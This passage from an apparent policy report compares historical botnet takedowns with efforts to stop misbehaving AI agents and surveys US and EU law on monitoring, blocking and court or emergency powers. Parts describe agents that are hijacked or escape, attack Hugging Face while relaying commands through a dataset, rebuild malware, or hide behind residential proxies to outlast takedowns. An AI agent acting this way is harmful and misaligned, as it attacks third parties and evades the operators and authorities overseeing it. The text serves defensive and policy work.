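Botnets are the closest precedent for misbehaving agents. In both cases, software on many machines does harm through networks whose operators are not involved, and the person who pays for the connection may not know about it. The comparison works well for an agent that has been hijacked or has left its permitted environment, but less well for one whose owner is directing the attack.

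Police, companies and network operators have been taking down botnets for about two decades. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) notes that the results are mixed and that few studies follow what the attackers do next. Five takedowns, each with a different method or target, give some idea of what happens afterwards.

### McColo: disconnecting a host

McColo was a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. Clayton (2009) reports in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that its customers ran botnets, fake pharmacies and sites with images of child sexual abuse, and that complaints achieved nothing. The Washington Post then showed its findings to the two carriers that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both disconnected the company on 11 November 2008.

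This cut off six large botnets from their controllers, so the infected machines were still online but were no longer being told what to send. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reports that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60%, and Google (2009) measured a drop of 70%. At the British access provider that Clayton studied, one filter had been rejecting up to 900,000 emails a day to addresses that didn't exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000.

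Four days later, McColo found a reseller that connected it to Telia, a European carrier, and the machines started sending spam again. Telia cancelled the connection within hours. Keeping McColo offline therefore depended on every other carrier refusing it too.

Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to recover fully, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Some of the control servers moved to Russia. The attackers had to infect new machines because the old malware kept trying to reach McColo. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that spammers were now building sturdier botnets, or running them below full capacity to avoid exposing another host.

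Four months of reduced spam was a good result for the effort of two carriers. But Spamhaus had warned about McColo for several years before anyone acted, and it assumed the disconnection had also set back any police investigations of McColo's customers.

### Conficker: blocking domain names

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. It had no fixed control server that a carrier could disconnect. Each day, every infected computer generated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could generate the list too and needed to register only one name to send new instructions, while defenders had to block all 250.

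*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes the response from the perspective of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. At first, the security company Support Intelligence registered the domain names at its own expense and pointed them at sinkholes. In February 2009, registries, which manage endings such as .com and .org, agreed to block the names. They joined Microsoft and others in a coalition that became the Conficker Working Group.

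Eight days after the coalition went public, Microsoft received reports of a new version. It chose from 50,000 names a day, spread over 110 endings. Suppose defenders had a 99.99% chance of blocking each name, and the chances were independent:

| Names per day | Calculation | Chance of blocking them all |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.9999²⁵⁰ | 97.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |

In practice, failures cluster by registry, because a registry that won't cooperate leaves all of its domain names open. Some national registries refused to act without a court order, and even a day's delay could spoil the response because the list of names changed daily. The registries also had to check that they weren't blocking names somebody already owned.

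According to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), small errors on two occasions in March let the botnet's author reach part of it. Nearly a million computers received the new version, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). These computers could pass updates directly to each other, so blocking domain names no longer isolated them. In April the botnet began installing fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought for $50 to $100.

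Even so, nearly all the members the Rendon Group interviewed thought the blocking had worked, because it kept the author from controlling most of the botnet. The attackers eventually abandoned the botnet. The members considered clean-up their biggest failure. About seven million computers still had the worm in October 2009, and nearly a million had it six years after the blocking began. Defenders couldn't send a removal program from the sinkholes, because Conficker accepted only code signed with a private key that presumably only its author had.

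### Emotet and Qakbot: removing the malware

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) explains that they redirected victims' machines to servers under police control. They also sent information to national computer emergency teams so the teams could start notifying victims.

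This time, the authorities also cleaned the infected machines. On 25 April, German police used the captured servers to send them a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes this as effectively wiping out the whole botnet.

Duncan (2021) reports in *Emotet Returns* that new Emotet emails appeared on 15 November 2021. Emotet used to install TrickBot, another criminal group's malware, on its victims' machines. This time TrickBot installed Emotet, so Emotet's operators got a new botnet without starting from nothing. Police had arrested two people and removed the Emotet software, but the operators still had their business partners.

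Emotet didn't return for almost ten months after its takedown, whereas spam started to recover two weeks after McColo's disconnection. Removing Emotet from victims' machines probably explains some of the difference, since its operators couldn't just reconnect to them. But the two cases differ in many other ways.

The FBI and its partners used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. According to the US Department of Justice, they found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. They redirected the botnet's traffic to FBI servers, which they used to make the infected computers download an uninstaller. The uninstaller removed Qakbot but not other malware that criminals had installed through it. The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

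Microsoft reported a small campaign of new Qakbot emails that December, less than four months after the takedown. In 2025, American prosecutors alleged that the group had also switched to ways of breaking into companies that didn't need a botnet, which would mean the takedown changed the group's methods more than its business.

### Aisuru, Kimwolf and residential proxies

Aisuru and Kimwolf are related botnets that consist largely of home devices, such as cheap television boxes. In January 2026, the American carrier Lumen reported that it had blocked traffic to more than 550 of their control servers since early October. That is more than five a day, so the botnets' operators were evidently replacing them. A carrier can block only the traffic that crosses its own network, so some infected devices could presumably still reach the same servers by another route.

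Domain seizures had a similar result. The Chinese security company XLab reported that Kimwolf lost its control domains at least three times in December 2025. It then began finding its servers through the Ethereum Name Service, which stores names on a blockchain, so no registry can withdraw them.

Kimwolf grew so quickly because of residential proxies. These services pass a customer's traffic through other people's home connections, so a website sees the address of an ordinary household. IST's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) explains that very few of the devices involved have malware. Most run an app or browser extension that seems normal but also relays traffic, and some devices from major retailers join a proxy network as soon as their owner plugs them in. Companies use the services for market research and to collect web data, including data for training AI models, while criminals use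 them to hide. Kimwolf's creators sent traffic through the proxies into people's home networks, where they could infect devices that a firewall would normally protect.

At the end of January 2026, Google took action against IPIDEA, a Chinese company that sold residential proxies under 13 brands. Google had counted more than 550 groups of attackers using IPIDEA's network in one week. Google removed hundreds of Android apps that contained the company's software, and the operation affected millions of devices.

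Removing an app disables the relay on every phone that has it, while a carrier would have to deal with one home at a time to do the same. Removal probably does little about devices whose owners never use Google's app store. IST met with access providers, researchers and police in the following days, and concluded that the problem was likely to grow and that access providers couldn't solve it alone.

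Residential proxies could also be useful to a misbehaving agent. An agent on a rented computer could appear to connect from a family's home, and a complaint about its IP address would go to the family's internet provider. Quarantining the family's connection would remove one relay from a pool of perhaps millions, and the agent would keep running.

### What access providers have achieved

The OECD's *Proactive Policy Measures by Internet Service Providers against Botnets* reviews schemes in several countries in which access providers tell customers that their computers have malware and encourage them to act. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers access providers well placed to do this because they own the physical networks and deal directly with customers. Earlier OECD research, reported in MarkJ's *OECD Study Nudges World Broadband ISPs to Crackdown on Botnets and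 SPAM* (2010), found half of all infected machines on the networks of just 50 providers.

Asghari and colleagues tested whether national anti-botnet schemes in countries such as Germany, Australia and Japan had sped up the clean-up of infected machines. These schemes typically collect data on infections, pass it to access providers and offer help to customers. Conficker made a good test because its attackers had abandoned it, so any fall in infections mostly reflected clean-up. The sinkholes had also logged infected machines for more than five years.

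The national schemes had no visible effect. In the median country of the 62 studied, infections shrank by 0.9% a week, a rate at which halving them takes about 18 months. In many countries, people replaced old versions of Windows faster than the worm disappeared. Differences between countries in technological development and software piracy explained most of the variation in how many machines were infected at the peak.

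Participants in the German and Dutch schemes said access providers did receive the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored the infections because defenders had already neutralised the botnet. But a machine with one infection is often open to others. About 15% of the addresses with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. The overlap was 6% when Asghari and colleagues compared the lists day by day.

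The evidence for quarantine is stronger. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial at a medium-sized European access provider. It included 123 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, malware that attacks cameras, routers and other connected gadgets. One group was told nothing for 14 days, one got an email, and one was quarantined, with access to only 41 approved domains.

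| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

The researchers watched for another 21 days and counted a customer as clean only if the infection didn't reappear. Email made no detectable difference. Quarantine cleaned up one extra customer for every five or six the provider cut off, because most of the others would have recovered anyway. Restarting a device removes Mirai, which probably explains part of the high recovery rate among customers who weren't notified. The trial was small, so its results are compatible with a benefit from quarantine of about 3 to 33 percentage points.

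In the laboratory, most vulnerable devices were reinfected with Mirai within an hour of restarting. Yet of 97 customers quarantined before the trial began, only five reappeared in the data over the next five months, and Çetin and colleagues don't know why.

Many customers also misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their PC, which doesn't clean an infected camera. But around 40% unplugged a device, which works even if the owner doesn't understand the malware. Among the 97 earlier customers, 19% said they couldn't work because of the quarantine, and 5% threatened to cancel their contracts.

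*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of quarantine, covered 1,208 customers with many kinds of malware. The provider let customers restore their own connections the first two times they were quarantined, and about two-thirds did. Of these, 71% had actually removed the infection during their first quarantine. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have done so without quarantine, but it suggests that most people don't just click past the warning.

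The main limit is detection. In the 2019 trial, the provider acted only on an outside list of infected machines. On a typical day, that list covered about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could detect with their own sensors. Providers also gain little from a programme that makes half the quarantined customers call the help desk.

Customers don't always accept the diagnosis, either. In the NANOG discussion of Kimwolf with Ramasubramanian, Benjamin Hatton, who works for a small access provider, described telling customers that a television box was using up their whole connection. Some replied that they had bought it from Walmart or Amazon, or accused the provider of trying to sell them cable television. Others in the discussion had seen users advise each other to switch off their provider's security service.

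### Why some agents are easier to stop than botnets

A hosted-model agent depends on its provider much more than an infected computer depends on its controller. The agent stops as soon as the provider stops replying, but a computer infected with Conficker could wait for weeks between instructions, so defenders had to keep blocking domain names every day. The provider can also ban a single account, whereas the carriers serving McColo had to disconnect all of McColo's customers.

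The ban has to last, though. McColo's few hours on Telia's network were enough to restart the spam, and a new API key could restart an agent just as quickly. Attackers who pool many accounts have in effect prepared for a ban, much as Conficker's author did with 50,000 domain names.

Agents also tend to run where someone can switch them off. Çetin and colleagues found that 88% of the Mirai-infected addresses they recorded were on home broadband networks and only 0.2% belonged to hosting companies. By contrast, nearly all the OpenClaw agents in the internet scan described earlier were on cloud or hosting networks, although that scan missed agents behind home routers. A cloud host can freeze a customer's machine directly, whereas an access provider has to persuade a household to find and unplug the infected device.

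Calling the operator is sometimes enough to stop misbehaving agents. Nobody knew who wrote Conficker, so Microsoft offered $250,000 for information, and calling the owners of millions of infected computers wasn't practical. OpenAI, by contrast, could stop all of its own agents in July 2026, and it wanted to once it understood what they were doing. If Hugging Face had known whom to call on the first day, one call might have done more than blackholing the agents' traffic.

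An honest user whose agent misbehaves should be easier to help than the owner of an infected camera, because they installed the agent, know which computer it is on, and can close it. Quarantine would probably alert them to the problem, as it did for owners of devices infected with Mirai. It would be less useful against an owner who wants the attack to continue.

### Why others are harder

Cutting the command channel stops a botnet because the machines do nothing useful for the attacker without orders. Machines infected with Conficker spent years contacting sinkholes without receiving any. A self-hosted agent can choose its own next step, so it might keep pursuing its last goal after losing contact with its owner. Blocking the channel would stop new instructions and perhaps the delivery of stolen data, but an agent inside a victim's network could still delete files or break into other machines.

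The channel may also be harder to cut. McColo's carriers could disconnect the whole company because so much of its business was criminal, and Conficker's domain names were mostly random strings that nobody else wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged commands and results through a dataset on Hugging Face itself. Kimwolf's use of a blockchain suggests that botnets are also moving towards services that defenders can't block without affecting other users.

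Botnets are easier to recognise than AI agents because every infected machine runs much the same code. Mirai's programmers took a shortcut that put the target's address in a field of each scanning packet that normally holds a random 32-bit number. An unrelated packet would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion, so Çetin and colleagues could pick out Mirai's scans with almost no false alarms. By comparison, Deep Fingerprinting, the best of the methods in the ANT table, wrongly flagged about one harmless agent run in 95.

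Agents share code, so a network operator may well recognise Claude Code or OpenClaw. A Mirai scan is always hostile, but recognising a popular agent program doesn't show that the agent is misbehaving, because nearly everyone who runs one is doing ordinary work.

Agents are also harder to remove than botnet malware. Police could clean up Emotet and Qakbot because they gained control of servers from which the malware accepted new code. There is no equivalent way to remove agents in general. Someone who took over an agents' message board could post an instruction to stop, and some agents might obey it, but developers train models to ignore instructions from strangers. Removing self-hosted agents therefore requires finding each machine and getting its owner or cloud host to act, which is slower.

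Speed may be the most important difference. Spammers needed four months to recover from McColo, and Emotet's operators were gone for almost ten. People presumably spent much of that time on tasks such as finding a new host, rewriting malware and rebuilding business relationships. Agents can already do some of this work, including rebuilding malware, as in the suspected Russian operation that Anthropic described.

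Some parts of recovering from a takedown will speed up more than others. An attacker who loses thousands of hijacked machines still has to break into new ones, and verified accounts, money and powerful hardware are hard to replace in minutes. A takedown that removes these should last longer than one that removes a server address. Removing everything at once, as the police did with Emotet's several hundred servers, would also help. Lumen blocked Kimwolf's servers as it found them, which gave the operators time to set up the next ones, and an agent would need much less time than they did.

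## What the law lets operators monitor and block

Network operators need legal permission both to look for misbehaving agents and to block them. American law mainly restricts what access providers may read and disclose, and leaves them fairly free to block. EU law restricts both monitoring and blocking, with exceptions for security. Neither system requires operators to search all their traffic for misbehaving agents. Most of these rules predate AI agents, so it is unclear how courts would apply some of them.

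### Reading traffic in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of other people's communications, punishable by up to five years in prison. Its main section, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes an exception for operators' employees, who may intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is necessary to provide the service or protect "the rights or property of the provider". Congress expanded this exception in 1994, according to the Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*.

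The exception lets an operator inspect traffic only to protect itself. If an agent on a home connection floods the access provider's own routers, the provider can inspect the traffic. If the agent is guessing passwords on a shop's website, the provider's property is in no obvious danger. The provider could argue that the attack might get its addresses blocklisted, which would hurt its other customers. A court might accept this as a reason to examine one connection, but probably not to read everyone's messages.

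An operator can also intercept a communication if one of the parties consents. The shop is a party to every request the agent sends it, so it can record those requests and let its CDN read them. A model provider is also a party to the calls its models answer. An access provider isn't a party to its customers' communications, but it may ask customers to consent to security monitoring in their contracts. Some states, including California, require consent from all parties for many kinds of communication.

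Metadata has much less protection than the contents of communications. An operator may record that a communication began or ended in order to protect itself, another operator that helps carry the communication, or a user from "fraudulent, unlawful or abusive use" of the service. The Pen Register Act, a federal law on recording addressing information, has a similar exception. Flow records fit these exceptions well. The server name at the start of an encrypted connection probably counts as addressing information too. A court might treat the full address of a web page as contents, though, because it can reveal what someone is reading.

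### Telling others about a customer

In 1986, Congress extended privacy protection to data that operators store. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 99-541* (1986) had warned that such data might have no constitutional protection, because a third party controls it. The resulting Stored Communications Act limits what companies that serve the public may disclose voluntarily:

| Information | To another company | To the government |
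|---|---|---|
| Contents of messages | With consent, or when necessary to protect the operator's own rights or property | The same, plus emergencies that threaten life or serious injury, and evidence of a crime that the operator came across inadvertently |
| Customer's name and connection records | Generally allowed, unless another law forbids it | With consent, to protect the operator's own rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury |

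An access provider may therefore find it easier to give a customer's name to the shop than to the FBI. Cable companies have less freedom, because a separate privacy law usually requires the customer's consent or a court order before they disclose it. The government can also compel disclosure, using a subpoena for a customer's name and address and generally a warrant for the contents of messages. Investigators can tell an operator to preserve records for 90 days while they get the subpoena or warrant.

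The exception for reporting to the police covers only messages that an operator obtained "inadvertently". An operator that comes across an agent's attack while fixing a fault can therefore pass on the messages, but it can't rely on the exception if it deliberately searches its customers' messages for attacks.

A victim can also invite the police to monitor an intruder. Under the Wiretap Act's rule on computer trespassers, investigators need no wiretap order if four conditions hold:

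- The owner of the computer authorises the interception.
- The investigation is lawful.
- The investigators have reasonable grounds to think that the messages are relevant.
- The interception collects only messages to or from the trespasser.

Hugging Face could probably have relied on this rule to monitor its compromised machines in July 2026. The last condition would have made it harder to monitor the agents' relays, which might also have carried other people's traffic. It is also unclear who the trespasser is when an agent breaks in against its developer's wishes, because the law assumes the trespasser is a person.

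### The threat-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies broader permission than these older laws. A company may monitor its own systems, including data that passes through them, to protect any computer system from attack. It may also share technical signs of an attack, such as an address or a piece of malware, with other companies and the government, but it must first remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. Companies that follow the act's rules can't be sued for this monitoring and sharing.

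The difference could be important for an access provider, because the act also covers threats to others. It could let the provider look into an attack on the shop. But it doesn't allow operators to break into or damage other people's computers, so a provider couldn't hack into a customer's laptop and delete the agent. The act also creates no duty to share a warning or act on one.

The act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Banks, utilities and other industries want its protection from lawsuits to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hope to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that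 any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The act covers technical details like the storage account and hostname that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in. If it lapses, companies could still share many such details under the older laws, but their lawyers would have more reason to hesitate. A lapse would come at a bad time for an alert exchange like the one Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose.

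### Monitoring in the European Union

The 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires EU countries to protect the confidentiality of communications, covering both contents and metadata. Nobody except the users may intercept or store the contents or metadata without the users' consent, unless a national law allows it or the storage is technically necessary to deliver the message. Providers must erase or anonymise metadata when they no longer need it to carry the communication, with exceptions for purposes such as billing.

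Security monitoring is still possible. The directive also requires providers to keep their services secure. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. BEREC (2020), the body of European telecoms regulators, considers that access providers are often justified in monitoring for security and accepts that this monitoring may run continuously in the background. Blocking, however, should start only when the system detects a concrete threat.

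BEREC distinguishes between packet headers, which contain details such as addresses and ports, and the content packets carry. In everyday traffic management, providers may look only at the headers. This limit doesn't apply to security measures, but privacy laws still do, so a provider can't read a customer's messages just because it has a security reason. Collecting flow records is therefore legally much safer than deep inspection. Traffic fingerprinting falls somewhere in between, because it tries to infer what the content is about from metadata alone.

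The EU protects confidentiality so strictly that messaging services needed a temporary exemption from the ePrivacy rules to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. The exemption lapsed, and by July 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to let services resume scanning, according to Telecompaper's *EU council seeks to reinstate interim measures against online child sexual abuse*. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that Parliament voted that month for a more limited exemption. An access provider that wanted to search everyone's messages for misbehaving agents would be asking for a much broader exemption.

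Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, bars governments from imposing a general obligation on access providers, cloud hosts and CDNs to monitor what they carry or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule in *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011), ruling that a Belgian court couldn't make an access provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music indefinitely and at its own expense.

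Article 8 limits what operators can be ordered to do, not what they do voluntarily. An operator doesn't lose the DSA's protection from liability just because it investigates illegal activity in good faith, but the privacy laws still limit how far the investigation may go.

### Common carriage and blocking in the United States

A common carrier must serve all comers without unreasonable discrimination. The idea comes from railways and public utilities, and American law has long applied it to telephone companies. Under federal law, only companies that provide a "telecommunications service" are common carriers, so the main question for internet access is whether it counts as that or as an "information service". A telecommunications service carries what the user chooses, to where the user chooses, without changing it. An information service lets the user do things such as store, process or retrieve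 information.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, changed its answer several times:

| Year | What happened | Were access providers common carriers? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | The FCC treated internet access as an information service | No |
| 2015 | The FCC reclassified it and imposed net neutrality rules | Yes |
| 2018 | The FCC reversed the decision | No |
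| 2024 | The FCC restored the 2015 approach, but a court suspended the order | Yes, on paper |
| 2025 | A federal appeals court set the 2024 order aside | No |

Net neutrality is the principle that access providers should treat all traffic equally, without blocking or slowing some of it. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, holding that access providers offer only an information service. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of the law and so upheld both its 2015 net neutrality order and the reversal of that order. The Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024, which left the Sixth Circuit free to interpret the law itself. Unless Congress acts, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile internet access, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025).

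The ruling probably makes little difference to blocking real attacks, because the FCC's rules protected lawful traffic and already allowed reasonable network management, including dealing with traffic that harms the network. It matters more when a provider blocks lawful traffic by mistake or uses security as an excuse. For example, a provider that slows a rival's AI agents and calls it a security measure would no longer have to justify this to the FCC. *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, adds a privacy concern, since EPIC had expected the rules to make providers more accountable for how they handle customers' data.

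State net neutrality laws remain in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. California's, the strongest, forbids access providers from blocking or degrading lawful traffic, except for reasonable network management, and allows reasonable efforts to deal with unlawful activity. A provider there could block an agent's password guessing but would have trouble defending a ban on all AI agents.

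Federal funding terms that the Trump administration introduced in 2025 have put even these laws in doubt. States that accept money from a large broadband programme must stop enforcing their net neutrality rules. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, reports that California was the last state to accept, taking $1.4 billion in November 2026 while saying it would stand by its law. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* adds that California told the federal agency it didn't think it had to stop enforcing the law. The federal government may disagree, so the dispute could end up in court.

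Most American access providers face few rules, so they can act under their contracts, which typically forbid customers from attacking other systems. Cloud hosts, transit carriers and CDNs have even more freedom, because the FCC's rules and California's law apply only to internet access for the general public.

### The EU's security exception

EU internet access providers must still treat all traffic equally. Article 3(3) of Regulation 2015/2120 (the Open Internet Regulation) forbids them to block, slow down or interfere with particular content, applications or services, except to comply with the law or a court order, preserve security, or deal with exceptional or temporary congestion. The security exception covers the network, services that people reach through it, and users' own equipment. Providers may use these exceptions only when necessary and only for as long as necessary.

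This is broader than the American wiretap exception because it isn't limited to the provider's own property. An attack on the shop's website could qualify because the website is a service people reach through the network. BEREC's examples of acceptable measures include blocking addresses that are the source of an attack or show clear signs of belonging to a botnet. Providers can also act on complaints from users or on blocklists from recognised security organisations. Permanent filters can be lawful too. Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, gives the example of filters that stop packets with false source addresses.

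BEREC also warns that providers could use security as an excuse to get around the regulation, because security is such a broad concept. It tells national regulators to ask providers for a justification where necessary. Its guidelines aren't binding law, but BEREC (2022) expects regulators to take "utmost account" of them. RTR, the Austrian regulator, lists the June 2022 version as the current one.

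*Guideline on assessing security measures in the context of Article 3(3)* (Vytogianni and Dekker, 2018) suggests four questions for a regulator assessing such a justification: how serious the risk is, how much the measure reduces it, how much harmless traffic it affects, and whether it is normal practice in the industry. One of its invented examples is a provider that blocks two ports to contain the Mirai botnet. Vytogianni and Dekker wrote the guideline for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after a survey of 38 providers.

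Suppose the risk is serious because an agent on a home connection is attacking the shop's remote login service. The other three tests might turn out like this:

| Test | Block remote logins from the home to the shop | Slow the whole home to 64 kilobits a second | Block a model provider for all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Stops this attack, but the agent could choose another target | Leaves enough bandwidth to keep guessing passwords | Stops the agent only if it uses that provider |
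| Proportionality | Almost no side effects | Makes the connection nearly useless for the family | Stops huge numbers of harmless agents |
| Normal practice | Yes | Unusual | No |

Slowing a connection could be harder to justify legally than blocking part of it, even though it seems milder, because it does little against an agent. A narrow block is the safest choice in this example. An alarm from a traffic classifier would be weak support for any of these measures if only one alarm in a hundred pointed to a harmful agent.

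The regulation applies only to companies that provide internet access, and BEREC excludes connections between networks from the rule on equal treatment. A cloud host can suspend a customer without passing these tests, although the DSA requires it to explain many restrictions to the customer. An access provider's own DNS server falls under the rules, so the provider can't avoid them by blocking a domain name instead of an IP address.

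These rules may change. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would combine much of the EU's telecoms law (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The proposal would amend the Open Internet Regulation and the ePrivacy Directive. Parliament was still considering it in late October, when Stecher (2026) criticised the lead legislator's draft report in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*. The Commission says it is keeping the principle of net neutrality. But Tech Policy Press' *EU's Digital Networks Act Leaves Big Tech Untouched, Sparks Net Neutrality Concerns* reports that the rights group epicenter.works objects to the removal of 18 of the Open Internet Regulation's 19 recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret it. One recital requires a strict reading of the exceptions, and another gives examples of legitimate security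 measures. Without them, providers and regulators might disagree more often about what counts as security.

### What courts can order

Courts can order operators to take action that the law otherwise leaves optional. In the United States, a company that an agent has attacked can sue the people behind the agent, even before learning their names, and ask for an injunction. To get a preliminary injunction, the company must show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the order is fair to both sides and in the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the other side. This order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.

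An injunction against an attacker binds the parties and those who knowingly work with them, but it doesn't automatically bind every operator that carries the attacker's traffic. Courts have, however, used the All Writs Act to make outside companies help carry out their orders. Several botnet takedowns relied on court orders to seize domain names or servers. Similar orders could work against an agent that uses its own domain, but an agent that sends commands through a dataset on Hugging Face has no infrastructure of its own to seize. The judge would need to order Hugging Face to remove the dataset, though the company would probably do so without an order.

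EU courts can also order operators to end or prevent an infringement, even when the operators aren't liable. In *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), a copyright case, the Court of Justice accepted an order to block a website but required that the provider's measures not needlessly block access to lawful information. An order to block a broad, growing list of shared addresses, like the one behind Spain's football blocks, is hard to reconcile with that condition.

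Criminal investigators need a warrant to search a computer. American judges could normally approve searches only in their own district, which was a problem when a crime involved computers all over the country. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge approve remote searches outside the district in two situations:

- **Hidden location.** Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is, for example with Tor.
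- **Many damaged computers.** Investigators are looking into a computer-damage offence, and the victims' computers are in five or more districts.

The second situation fits an agent that has copied itself onto thousands of hijacked machines. Police have used warrants of this kind to remove botnet malware and could try to remove copies of the agent the same way. The second situation wouldn't cover an attacker's own computer, because nobody has hijacked it, but the first might if the agent hides its location.

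Under Rule 41, investigators still need probable cause and must describe what they plan to search and seize. They must also make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, though they can do this after the search. The warrant doesn't give them a technical way into the machines, and it doesn't clearly authorise searches of computers abroad. Reaching every copy of an agent would probably require help from several countries.

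Each EU country has its own rules on remote searches. Cross-border requests for data became faster on 18 August 2026, when the EU's e-Evidence Regulation began to apply. Authorities in one country can now order many kinds of service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These orders might help identify an agent's owner, but even in an emergency the agent can do a lot of damage before the eight-hour deadline.

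### Emergency powers over communications

The American president has much stronger powers in an emergency. Under section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, the government can close communications facilities or take control of them. The conditions depend on the technology:

| Facilities | What the president must first proclaim |
|---|---|
| Radio, which would presumably include mobile phone masts | War or a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality |
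| Wire, which would presumably include the cables that carry internet traffic | War or a threat of war that involves the United States |

Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. That power expires no later than six months after the war or threat of war ends. For both kinds of facility, the president must also judge the action necessary for national security or defence, and the government must compensate the owners of facilities it takes over.

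An escaped agent might easily create a national emergency but not a threat of war. In that case, this section would let the president close mobile masts but not fibre cables, which would be a poor way to contain an agent in a data centre. If a foreign state were behind the agent, the president could more plausibly proclaim a threat of war. Courts often defer to presidents on such questions, but the Constitution, including its protection of speech, would still apply.

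Section 606 was written in the era of telephone exchanges and radio stations, so it is also unclear whether a rented computer at a cloud host counts as a facility for wire communication. Even if it does, using the power against a single agent would be excessive, because a court order or a phone call to the host would affect far fewer people.

The EU has no equivalent power over all member states' networks. Countries rely on their own emergency laws, and Article 3(3) lets access providers obey orders under those laws. BEREC notes that such orders must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which limits what a government can block even in an emergency.

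### A suspicious home connection

Suppose an access provider receives three complaints in one afternoon about password guessing from the same home address. Its flow records show thousands of short connections to the remote login ports of forty companies. The provider suspects an AI agent, but the source could also be an infected camera or a security tester working from home. It has five options:

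| Option | United States | European Union | Must the provider do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Flow records yes; contents only under an exception | Flow records if necessary and proportionate; contents only with consent or a specific legal basis | No |
| Notify the customer | Allowed | Allowed | Not usually; EU providers may have to warn customers who face a significant threat |
| Throttle or filter | Allowed under most contracts; state law may require a good reason | Allowed if it meets the security exception | Only under an order |
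| Disconnect | Allowed under most contracts | Allowed if nothing milder would work | Only under an order |
| Report | Technical details yes; the customer's name only under an exception | Technical details to the national emergency team; the name usually only on a lawful request | Not usually; EU providers must report serious incidents that affect their own service |

The provider should start by checking its own records to see which customer had the address at the time. Both legal systems allow this, provided it still has the records. It can then look at the flow records for that one connection. Reading the contents would carry much greater legal risk and probably achieve nothing, because remote logins are encrypted.

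Next, the provider could block outgoing remote logins from the home and call the customer. The family could still browse the web and work, and the provider could lift the block within minutes. If the customer is a security tester, a letter from the companies being tested would settle the matter. If the customer says an agent was running unattended and switches it off, the provider can watch the flow records for a few days and then remove the block.

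If the attack moves to other ports, or the customer refuses to help, quarantine or disconnection becomes easier to justify. An American provider can rely on its contract, while an EU provider should record why the narrow filter failed, since a regulator may ask. Both should check whether the family's phone service uses the same connection, because cutting that connection could prevent an emergency call.

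The two systems differ most in reporting. The American provider can send attack details to other companies and the government under the 2015 act while that act remains in force. It may also be able to tell the forty victims who the customer is, although that would be unwise before it knows who is responsible. An EU provider would normally withhold the customer's name until a court or another authority asked for it, but it can voluntarily send the technical details to the national computer emergency team.

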